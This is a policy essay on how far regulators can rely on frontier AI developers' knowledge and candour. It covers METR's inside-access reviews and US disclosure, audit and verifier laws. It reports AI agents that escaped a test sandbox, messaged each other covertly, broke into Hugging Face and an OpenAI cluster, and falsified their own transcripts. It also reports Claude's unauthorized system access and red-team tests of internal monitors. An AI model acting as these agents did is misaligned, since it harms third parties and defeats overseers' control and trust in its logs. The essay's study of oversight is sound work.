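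Stigler tested the idea on the truck weight limits that American states set in the early 1930s. Limits tended to be looser in states where farmers owned many trucks, and stricter where trucks competed most directly with the railways.

Some critics say AI developers weaken rules to save money, while others say they want strict rules to keep out smaller rivals. Fortune (2023) quotes the investor Marc Andreessen warning about "CEOs who stand to make more money if regulatory barriers are erected". An opinion piece in The Wall Street Journal, republished by his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, claims that the true purpose of AI regulation is to suppress open-source AI and deter startups. The firm invests in startups, so it also has a stake.

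This second charge does not apply well to Anthropic's 2026 proposal, which exempts smaller companies. The proposal could still burden a large competitor that had spent less on safety.

Both accusations can be true of the same company. A developer with a big safety team might welcome expensive tests and fight any law that made it pay for accidents. The regulator may not even know which way its advice is biased. If a developer can profit from a strict rule, she no longer has more reason to trust its warnings than its reassurances.

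Companies often have mixed motives. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said in 2023 that sharing powerful AI openly would come to look unwise because people could easily use it to do great harm. But he also admitted that safety was still a weaker reason than competition for keeping OpenAI's methods secret. An outsider could not have told from the secrecy alone which reason mattered more.

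### Bias without lying

An adviser can be sincere and still biased. *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) describes an experiment in which pairs of volunteers read the same papers from a lawsuit over a road accident, one assigned to the plaintiff and the other to the defendant, and predicted what a judge would award. When volunteers knew their side before reading, the plaintiffs' predictions were about $18,600 higher than the defendants'. When they learned it only after reading, the gap was about $6,900. The volunteers were paid for accurate predictions, so most of the larger gap probably came from how they read the evidence.

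Staff at frontier developers learn which side they are on before they see most of the evidence. Three things could bend their judgement.

- Hiring. People who think nobody should build more powerful AI are unlikely to apply for a job building it, and staff who come to think so often leave. The average opinion inside the company can then change without anyone changing their mind.
- Equity. Many employees own shares whose value depends on successful releases. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit papers also threatened departing staff with the loss of shares they had already earned if they refused to promise not to criticize the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked on *AI 2027*, refused.
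- Group belief. Employees cannot discuss secret results with outsiders, so they hear mostly from colleagues who share their assumptions.

Not all of these pressures make people complacent. Someone who joined Anthropic out of fear of AI may overrate its dangers, and company leaders have foreseen the pace of progress better than most outsiders. Insiders may be more tempted to misjudge their own company than the dangers of AI. An employee who sincerely believes that AI is very dangerous and that her employer is the safest company to build it can easily conclude that her employer should stay ahead.

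Good internal checks could correct some of this, but OpenAI's were weak when Nicholas Caputo, a legal researcher at Oxford, examined them in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (2024). He describes a Safety Advisory Group that received warnings about dangerous abilities and decided whether to send them to OpenAI's leaders and board. The chief executive appointed the group's members, and nothing in OpenAI's written framework protected them from dismissal. The board depended on this group for information it might need to overrule the chief executive.

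OpenAI's board had already faced the same information asymmetry as a government, even though it had full legal authority over the company. In November 2023 it dismissed Sam Altman for being "not consistently candid", but he returned within days and most of the directors left. Helen Toner, one of those who left, later said that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. By October 2024, according to Caputo, almost half of the company's AI safety researchers had left.

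Caputo suggests treating internal safety teams like the US Federal Reserve, which has governors who serve long terms and funding that does not depend on the president. A company could protect the team's members from dismissal, have the board approve their appointments, and pay for their work from a separate fund. He still thinks government regulation would be necessary. Such protections would help staff who see a problem and are afraid to report it, but would do less for staff who have sincerely convinced themselves that there is no problem.

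### A survey in which lab staff were keener on safety rules

Having a stake does not always make insiders resist oversight. In a survey from spring 2023, employees of frontier developers supported safety practices more strongly than any other group. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports the answers of 51 experts, out of 92 invited, on whether companies trying to build human-level AI should adopt 50 such practices. At least 98% of respondents agreed with outside audits of models and with tests for dangerous abilities. The table shows average support by workplace, on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement).

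| Practice | Lab staff | Academics | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 practices | 1.54 | 1.16 | 1.36 |
| Let other labs' researchers examine powerful models before release | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Give independent researchers access to released models | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Notify people whom a model will harm before release | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Notify the relevant government body before release | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

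Lab staff were keener than everyone else on letting other researchers look at their models, but less keen on telling the government before a release. They were also less supportive of pausing development when a model shows dangerous abilities (1.4, against 1.9 for everyone else). This looks like what one would expect from people who sincerely favour safety but would rather keep the decisions in their own field.

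The samples, 25 people from labs and 13 from each of the other two groups, are too small to confirm it. None of the differences on individual practices was statistically significant. The difference across all 50 practices was significant, but that test treated each person's answers as independent, which overstates the strength of the result.

The survey also chose people for their record in AI safety and governance, so the lab staff were probably not typical of their companies. It asked about broad principles, such as whether somebody should audit models. An employee can agree to that without giving anything up, but agreeing to delay next month's release could cost the company a great deal.

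### The *Pacing the Frontier* letter

In July 2026 a much larger group of insiders asked for something closer to outside control. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public letter from employees of frontier AI companies, warns that AI may soon automate AI research, so that progress "rapidly accelerates beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace that progress deliberately, but it does not yet ask anyone to slow down.

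The letter came out on 28 July with 1,134 signatures and had 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison (2026). Signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. According to a count Zvi Mowshowitz relayed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, 9.8% of Anthropic staff, 3.3% of OpenAI staff and 1.9% of Google DeepMind staff had signed on the first day. Most employees therefore did not sign, although senior researchers were more likely to.

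A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing this. But Hugging Face had detected the break-in, contained it and reported it to law enforcement before OpenAI connected the break-in to its own tests (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

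In the letter, people with valuable shares in AI companies asked a government to prepare a way of slowing those companies down, which is evidence that insiders don't always want weaker rules. But signing required little sacrifice, because the letter gives no date or danger level at which anyone would have to slow down. Employees could sign it whether they expected a slowdown next year or never.

The AI insiders' request for a way to slow AI drew criticism from several sides. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026) quotes a comment by Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive: "It is their company. They could just stop." The signatories answer that no company can safely stop alone. If Anthropic paused and OpenAI did not, Anthropic would lose customers and researchers while the danger stayed much the same. Each company may therefore keep racing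 even if all of them would prefer to slow down together.

That answer is reasonable, but a company that never meant to slow down could use it as an excuse. A better test is what companies do without waiting for their rivals. John Schulman, who signed as chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. OpenAI's pause shows that a company can stop temporarily on its own when it is worried enough.

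The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies slowed down. The letter's request for an international effort partly answers this. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* adds that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones to some extent, because they learn from American models and would have less to copy or steal.

Scott (2026) makes a broader criticism in an article first published by Truthout. He accepts that many signatories may be sincere and that a coordinated slowdown may be necessary. But he asks who would decide when to slow down and who would oversee the companies, which the letter does not specify. He fears that the companies creating the risks will become "coauthors of the rules meant to restrain them". He also thinks talk of future catastrophe distracts from existing harms, such as wrongful arrests based on faulty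 facial recognition.

This objection would stand even if every signatory were completely honest. People who decide which dangers a law should address have a lot of influence over it, and people harmed by a police department did not help draft the letter. Still, the objection is more a reason to add other people to the discussion than to ignore the warning.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, thought the letter was too soft. He argued that if experts disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would praise the engineers for saying that better commutes were "not guaranteed". He thought the signatories were not fully candid because they toned down their fears to attract more names. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was deliberately vague but thought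 this was the right choice.

The industry also gave officials conflicting advice, sometimes from within the same company. Four days before the letter, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others had called for wider use of AI models that anyone can download, and for the government to avoid restrictions that might slow development. By 3 August more than 270 companies and organizations had signed that statement, Scott reports, including Google and OpenAI, whose employees were signing the letter. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed *Pacing the Frontier*, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, complained that rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

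Some ways of slowing AI would depend less than others on anyone's candour. The AI Futures Project thinks the ideal rule would limit how much risk each company may create, as judged by outside assessors, but expects companies to press those assessors to call their models safe. A cruder rule would make each company use, for example, at least 70% of its computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research that it has to publish. Because rivals could copy the published results, companies would have little reason to pass off other research as safety work. Computing power is also easier to measure than risk, though auditors would still need extensive access inside the companies to confirm the numbers.

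## What outside evaluators found when given inside access

If developers know more than outsiders mainly because outsiders lack inside access, then outsiders who get it should soon judge about as well as the developers' own staff, and the shortfall premise would be false. Three episodes in 2026 came close to testing this. In each, staff at METR, the non-profit that measures how long a task AI models can complete, received evidence that the public could not see.

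### Who knew about the Hugging Face attack

The first episode followed the July cybersecurity test in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The table shows what OpenAI knew at each stage, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date | Event | What OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | During training, agents leave messages for one another and reach the internet, though OpenAI allows neither | One team sees some of this |
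| 5 July | After agents knock out an internal service, security staff open an investigation, repair the service and let testing resume | The leaders of the response do not know about the messages |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents compromise Hugging Face's systems | It has not noticed |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in | It has not linked the break-in to its own tests |
| 19 July | A security alert leads staff to the agents, which have also taken control of an OpenAI research cluster | Its own systems are affected |
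| 20 July | Staff link the agents to Hugging Face | Its agents carried out the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | |

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did, even though OpenAI had the records of its agents' actions and Hugging Face had none of them. OpenAI's first alert came eight days after the break-in began. The warning from late May did not get beyond the team that had seen it, much as an engineer's warning about relief valves had failed to reach Three Mile Island. A company's leaders can therefore be unaware of facts in its own files, which weakens any argument based on what "the developer" knows.

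People outside the two companies could learn only what the companies chose to publish. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives wanted more detail, including how the model had justified its behaviour to itself. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, avoided journalists' questions because the company was still investigating. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, asked OpenAI for "radical transparency" and for details that the whole industry could study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. His staff could examine what the agents had done on Hugging Face's servers, but OpenAI held the records of the agents' reasoning.

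### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI let three outsiders read those records: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who joined them under contract. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices from 29 July. The company invited them back twice in August, once to answer questions about its data and once to supply transcripts they had found missing.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart shared an unauthorized message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had impossible tasks, because the test's designers had not realized that some of its problems had no solution.

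The investigators also revised the explanation of why the agents attacked. OpenAI (2026) first said that the agents wanted the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. The agents had already worked out the answers but believed that the scoring program would reject any answer obtained by cheating. OpenAI had not included that check, so the attack on another company served no purpose. The investigators could also partly answer the executives' question from the transcripts, which showed that agents recognized that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined in anyway.

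This counts heavily against the shortfall premise. Three people corrected OpenAI's account of its own models after six days on site, and OpenAI drew on their work for its own report. But OpenAI's staff were also still investigating and might have reached the same conclusion without them. The three were also specialists in this kind of question, so a government inspector with six days and the same transcripts might have learned much less.

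OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, and almost all the transcripts came from the last week of that period. The scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later takeover of OpenAI's own systems, the company's handling of its investigation and its plans for preventing a repeat. Nobody from outside therefore examined why the warning in May went no further. A regulator would probably ask about that first, and the public has only OpenAI's own account of it.

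The evidence also had gaps. The roughly 1,300 transcripts were so long that the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. Some messages were missing from the data. The agents under investigation had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts the team evaluated. Future investigators may not be able to trust a company's logs even when the company is honest.

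OpenAI reviewed the report before publication and could remove anything that was not already public. It let the investigators quote 30 passages of the agents' reasoning word for word, while their private version included more than 100. The investigators wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from cuts they pointed out in the text.

A request from outside evaluators can prompt a company to check its own records more thoroughly, whatever the evaluators later conclude. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents in which Claude gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. While gathering transcripts for METR in August, staff noticed a set that the search had skipped, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes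 the much wider search that followed, which covered about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

### Checking a risk report without going inside

The second episode involved less access. Anthropic publishes risk reports arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR reviews parts of them. In May, METR (2026) had already judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated AI research. The company had relied partly on a survey about how people used its models, which METR considered weak evidence because the sample was small and the questions were coarse.

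Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. The company argued that its models probably had no strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if some misalignment remained.

On 20 October, METR staff members Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but for a different reason, which was that they thought the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its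 methods would reveal a higher risk if there was one.

The reason the risk is low affects what to expect from the next model. If good training keeps the risk low, a more capable model with the same training might also be safe, but if the models are safe only because they are weak, the risk will rise as they become more capable. A legislator who heard only that the company and its reviewer agreed would miss this difference.

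Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". They could check whether the company's argument was coherent, but not whether its monitoring worked as described. Anthropic may also have had better evidence that it left out. Still, the internal version contained examples missing from the public one, and these led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

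Practical tests are a better check on monitoring than any document. In March, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. In October, METR announced a similar exercise at OpenAI, in which a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee also found new weaknesses in three weeks. Both companies employ many more security specialists than METR does, but someone who has not built a system may more easily see how it could fail.

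### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The third episode gave METR the most access. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic on one question, how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

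METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The finding applies to well-specified tasks, where success is clearly defined. For its main measurement, METR used Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's benchmark index and divided the rate at which scores had risen since October 2025 by the rate before then.

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
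|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's models on the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index with other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the low figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR also guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, but is very unsure of that number.

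Within hours, an Associated Press story carried in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarized the result as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. That summary omits that the result applied only to well-specified tasks. A model could improve quickly on problems with a checkable answer and much more slowly at deciding which research is worth doing.

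Access changed the estimate only slightly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that an earlier Anthropic system card had already given a figure of about 1.7, well inside METR's margin of error. The internal data were more useful as evidence against another explanation, that progress had jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Someone could argue this from released models alone, but scores for unreleased models made it hard to believe.

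Mowshowitz, who had no inside access, was not surprised by the result, because staff at these companies had been saying much the same in public. But METR's team had not expected a large acceleration, and Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Well-informed people had evidently discounted what the companies said, which is reasonable when the speaker has a stake. METR could check the claim against internal records, so others no longer had to rely on Anthropic's word alone.

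### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote internally. In its August risk report, the company wrote that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this figure more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

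The public sentence was not false, since it matched Anthropic's best estimate, but it left out how close the estimate was and how unsure the company felt. Those omissions mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI that greatly accelerates AI research. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the policy's early warning threshold.

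On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic declared in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what current models had been observed to do. The timing does not prove that METR's work caused the announcement.

This episode counts against the candour premise, though less than Boeing's silence about its flight software does. Anthropic voluntarily gave METR the private wording, and it let readers see the comparison even though it had the right to remove non-public material from METR's review. But without an outsider who had read both versions, nobody outside Anthropic would have known that they differed.

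### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic removed much more from the main assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a warning that the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could still state its overall conclusions about risk, and it included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

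The missing material includes the analysis of possible research bottlenecks. METR reported none that would stop progress from accelerating further. Anyone planning for 2027 would want to know how strong the evidence for that is, but readers have to trust METR.

Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a sensible safety reason if one believes, as the company does, that AI may be advancing too fast. But a company protecting its trade secrets would make the same cuts, so an outsider cannot tell from the redactions which motive mattered more.

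Companies can also change their minds about what is too sensitive to publish. In late November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's pretraining loss curves, which show how well successive models predict text after the main stage of training. Anthropic followed in early December with its own curves and scores for three unreleased models, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). AI companies had long kept such curves among their closest secrets. It is unclear whether METR had to leave out any of these figures a month earlier.

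At about the same time, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish revealed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had each taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. SB 1047 would have used that number to decide which models to regulate. Legislators could have used this information when choosing a threshold, and a rival could have learned little from it about how to build a better model.

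Mowshowitz thinks the redactions were worth accepting to get the report, but he wants Congress to see the full version and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal to subpoena Anthropic. A UK parliamentary committee has also asked for the full report. If Anthropic is worried only that competitors would learn from the evidence, it could show the evidence to legislators in confidence. The legislators would need specialist help to understand it, though, and every additional reader makes a leak more likely.

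### The terms of the work

The three episodes gave the companies different powers over what METR could publish.

| Work | Evidence | Company's power over publication | What the company removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI incident, August | Transcripts and agents' messages | Could remove non-public information | Most of the word-for-word reasoning and some figures |
| Misalignment review, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could remove any part or veto the whole | Nothing |
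| Acceleration assessment, November | Internal data and interviews | Could remove non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic had the most power over the misalignment review but did not use it. It cut the most from the assessment for which it had given METR the most data. More access may therefore lead to a report with more cuts, because the evaluator has seen more that the company wants to keep secret.

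METR asks for some protections in return. In the November work, it kept the right to tell readers that Anthropic had redacted something and to say whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. Without that right, a report with its best evidence removed could look complete. METR also takes no payment from the companies for this work, though it accepts free use of their models. It estimated that the OpenAI investigation used about $400,000 worth of free model access.

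Anthropic now wants to make such access routine. In October it began treating METR's team as embedded evaluators, outside assessors with ongoing access. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR staff received company computers, desks and nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

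Anthropic wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything, because some of the information would help criminals or competitors. It asks evaluators for expertise, including knowledge of how tests of AI models go wrong, and for independence, which rules out owning shares in Anthropic or depending on it for money or operations. Two others, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, are working as evaluators. Anthropic was also in early talks about evaluation with Hugging Face, a recent victim of another developer's agents.

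### Too close, too small and without power

Some critics doubt that METR is independent. It began inside the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. The funder Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million in funding for the center in 2022. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic. These ties are indirect, and METR has been a separate organization since December 2023. It also has other funding, and raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026.

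METR's need for access is a more serious problem. Wijk and colleagues admit in a footnote to their OpenAI report that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this worry affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions and deserve credit for disclosing the pressure, but disclosure does not remove the bias, and readers cannot tell which sentences it softened. By Anthropic's standard, METR is independent in its finances but not fully in its operations, since it cannot do this work unless developers let it in.

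METR's published verdicts are the best evidence of its independence. In 2026 it called one Anthropic argument inadequately supported and another far from adequate, and it criticized the company's wording on the factor of two. Anthropic responded by giving METR more access. Readers can't see what METR chose to leave out, but this record doesn't look like that of a captured evaluator.

Cotra (2026), writing for herself and not for METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should not ask for this kind of trust. She thinks they should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. Readers could then tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one, and companies would find it harder to hire the friendly one. Rival developers could also copy safety methods that they would struggle to share in private. She thinks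 a careful reader of the OpenAI report can interpret it about as well as she can. The same is not true of the November assessment, because the redactions removed much of what a reader would need to check METR's judgement.

METR's size is another weakness. Fewer than three full-time people studied a company's entire research operation for 11 weeks, and three people had six days to examine an incident involving 1,200 agents. Small organizations are also easier to attack. METR (2026) disclosed that thieves stole a key to one of its accounts in March, and that attackers probed its systems in May and tried but failed to reach internal data. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterwards. METR has seen confidential information from several rival companies, so a successful break-in could be worse than a leak from any one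 of them.

METR has no power to make a company act, either, and unlike the commission on Three Mile Island, it can't compel witnesses to testify. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that the agents plausibly had "the means, motive, and opportunity" to start small rogue deployments, in which agents run without the company's permission, but not ones that would be hard to shut down. METR expected the danger to grow within months. OpenAI took part in the assessment, but in July it still took more than a week to notice what its agents were doing.

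### What access could not supply

Outsiders did well on factual questions once they had inside access. They established what OpenAI's agents had been trying to do, found weaknesses in two companies' monitoring, and noticed where Anthropic's public wording was more reassuring than its private estimate. The shortfall premise is hard to defend for questions like these, at least when the outsiders are specialists.

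Access helped less where the developers did not know the answer themselves. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Cotra argues that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. She thinks companies' safety claims are often too vague to verify, so evaluators should spend more effort producing evidence than checking those claims.

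All of this access also required the companies' permission. OpenAI decided which weeks the investigators could study, and Anthropic decided which evidence METR could print. A company with more to hide could have refused to allow either, which is why some proposed laws would make embedded evaluators compulsory.

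## How rules are designed around the knowledge gap

A law can replace voluntary access by requiring developers to report what they know or by giving someone else the right to find out. The main American laws and proposals of 2026 are all based on the premise that developers have information officials lack, since officials would otherwise not need to ask for it. They differ on whether developers can interpret that information and will report it honestly, and on who decides what to do next.

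### Disclosure laws

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish a safety framework and report risks and serious incidents to officials. Each developer chooses the tests, interprets the results and decides whether to release the model. Both laws are therefore based on the assumption that developers can judge their own systems and know how to govern them. Reporting is compulsory because developers might not volunteer bad news, but officials can check little of what they report.

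A company that already publishes such things can comply fairly easily. Anthropic wrote that much of its SB 53 framework had grown out of practices it had followed for years. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares state bills up to June 2026 and finds that the strictest ones failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Developers thus shaped these laws through their existing practices as well as through lobbying. The laws are still useful because a company can't legally drop a required practice when a competitor gets ahead, as it could when the practice was voluntary.

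The penalties are small. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and fines them at most $1 million for a first violation. That is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for even the smallest company covered.

A bigger weakness is that a company can report only what it has noticed. No reporting deadline would have helped OpenAI notice its agents' attack on Hugging Face sooner.

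### Annual audits

SB 315, which Illinois enacted in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. It is the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic supported the bill, as it had those in California and New York. An audit requirement is based on the assumptions that a company may leave something out and that an outsider could find it, so it is inconsistent with both the candour premise and the shortfall premise.

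The value of an audit depends on what the auditor checks. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026), a member of Fathom, a non-profit that promotes outside verification, contrasts an audit of whether a company kept its word with "an independent crash test" of its products. A developer could pass the first kind of audit every year by fully following a poor safety plan.

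A yearly audit is also slow for this industry. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and released Fable 5 to the public nine weeks later, so an auditor who visited once a year would often be writing about models the company had already replaced.

According to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), two federal proposals, the FRONTIER Act and a draft bill by Anthropic, would override SB 315 and the California and New York laws. If Congress passed either one before 2028, the Illinois audits might never begin, and a different kind of auditor would take over.

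### Licensed private verifiers

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has proposed what she calls regulatory markets. The government would decide what outcomes it wants, license private regulators, and require each developer to buy oversight from one of them. It might, for example, require that a model give no meaningful help to someone making a biological weapon. The private regulator would then decide how to test for this, and could change the tests as models improved.

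Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, calls his version private governance and compares it to bank supervision. Joining is voluntary, but a developer that joins must meet a higher standard of care and in return gains protection from lawsuits over what users do with its models. Most American bills call the private body an independent verification organization.

Weil (2026), a law professor and fellow of the Institute for Law & AI, describes the progress of these ideas in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*.

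- The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, who would audit how they manage risk and report to federal officials.
- California's SB 813 would have protected certified developers from some lawsuits, but it failed this session.
- Connecticut has enacted a pilot lasting several years. Its consumer-protection department may approve up to five verifiers, and their certificates will help a developer in court without fully protecting it.
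- Virginia has told a state commission to study the idea.

All of these assume that the shortfall premise is true of officials, who know too little to write technical rules, but not of private specialists, so developers are not the only ones who know enough. They also conflict with the transfer premise, because elected governments set the goals.

An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) supports the FRONTIER Act by pointing out that Boeing would not decide alone whether a plane with a structural problem was ready to fly. The example is awkward because Boeing's own employees approved much of the 737 MAX on the government's behalf.

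Weil sees a similar conflict of interest in the AI bills, because developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that sold mortgage securities could shop among rating agencies for the best rating. A verifier that fails too many models may likewise lose customers to a more lenient one.

The usual answer is that the government would revoke the licence of any verifier that was too lenient. Weil replies that officials would need real expertise to spot leniency, and private verifiers were meant to be used because officials lack that expertise. ARI, an advocacy group, proposes that the government do the testing first and gradually hand it over to approved private bodies. Officials would then know the work before they had to supervise it, but the government would have to hire scarce specialists immediately.

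### Who picks and pays the auditor

The best experiment on this conflict of interest took place in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The state required factories with a high potential for pollution to have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report a two-year trial they ran with the state's pollution regulator at 473 factories. About half the factories kept the old system, and the researchers changed several things at once for the rest.

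- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Independent technicians carried out back-checks, which means that they went to a random sample of the audited factories and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, a suspicious number of readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the back-checks showed that 59% did. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a reading as legal when it was not. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time and were more honest under the new one, which suggests the problem was their incentives more than their competence or character.

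Factories also polluted less once their auditors told the truth. Average emissions fell by a modest 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the worst polluters cut theirs. They had reason to worry about an honest report because the regulator could punish serious violations and even shut a plant down.

The trial cannot show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced all the changes together. It does show that outside auditors with the right skills may still be useless if the company they inspect can replace them.

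Central payment would carry over to AI most easily. A law could charge every frontier developer a fee and use the money to pay evaluators. But a company could still withhold future access, which was a concern for METR's investigators. A central body would therefore have to control evaluators' access as well as their pay.

Random assignment would be harder because it requires enough interchangeable auditors. Measuring smoke from a chimney is routine, and Gujarat had many firms that could do it. Anthropic has named only three outside evaluators, and they have different specialities. If the government drew one of three names each year, a developer could easily stay on good terms with all of them.

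Back-checks fall somewhere in between. A second team can rerun a test of whether a model finds software flaws and compare the scores. Repeating a judgement about whether the model would deceive its developer is harder, because there is no agreed way to measure that and no legal limit to compare it with. A regulator could still begin with the tests that are easy to repeat, since an evaluator caught skewing those results would lose credibility on the harder questions.

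### Compulsory insurance

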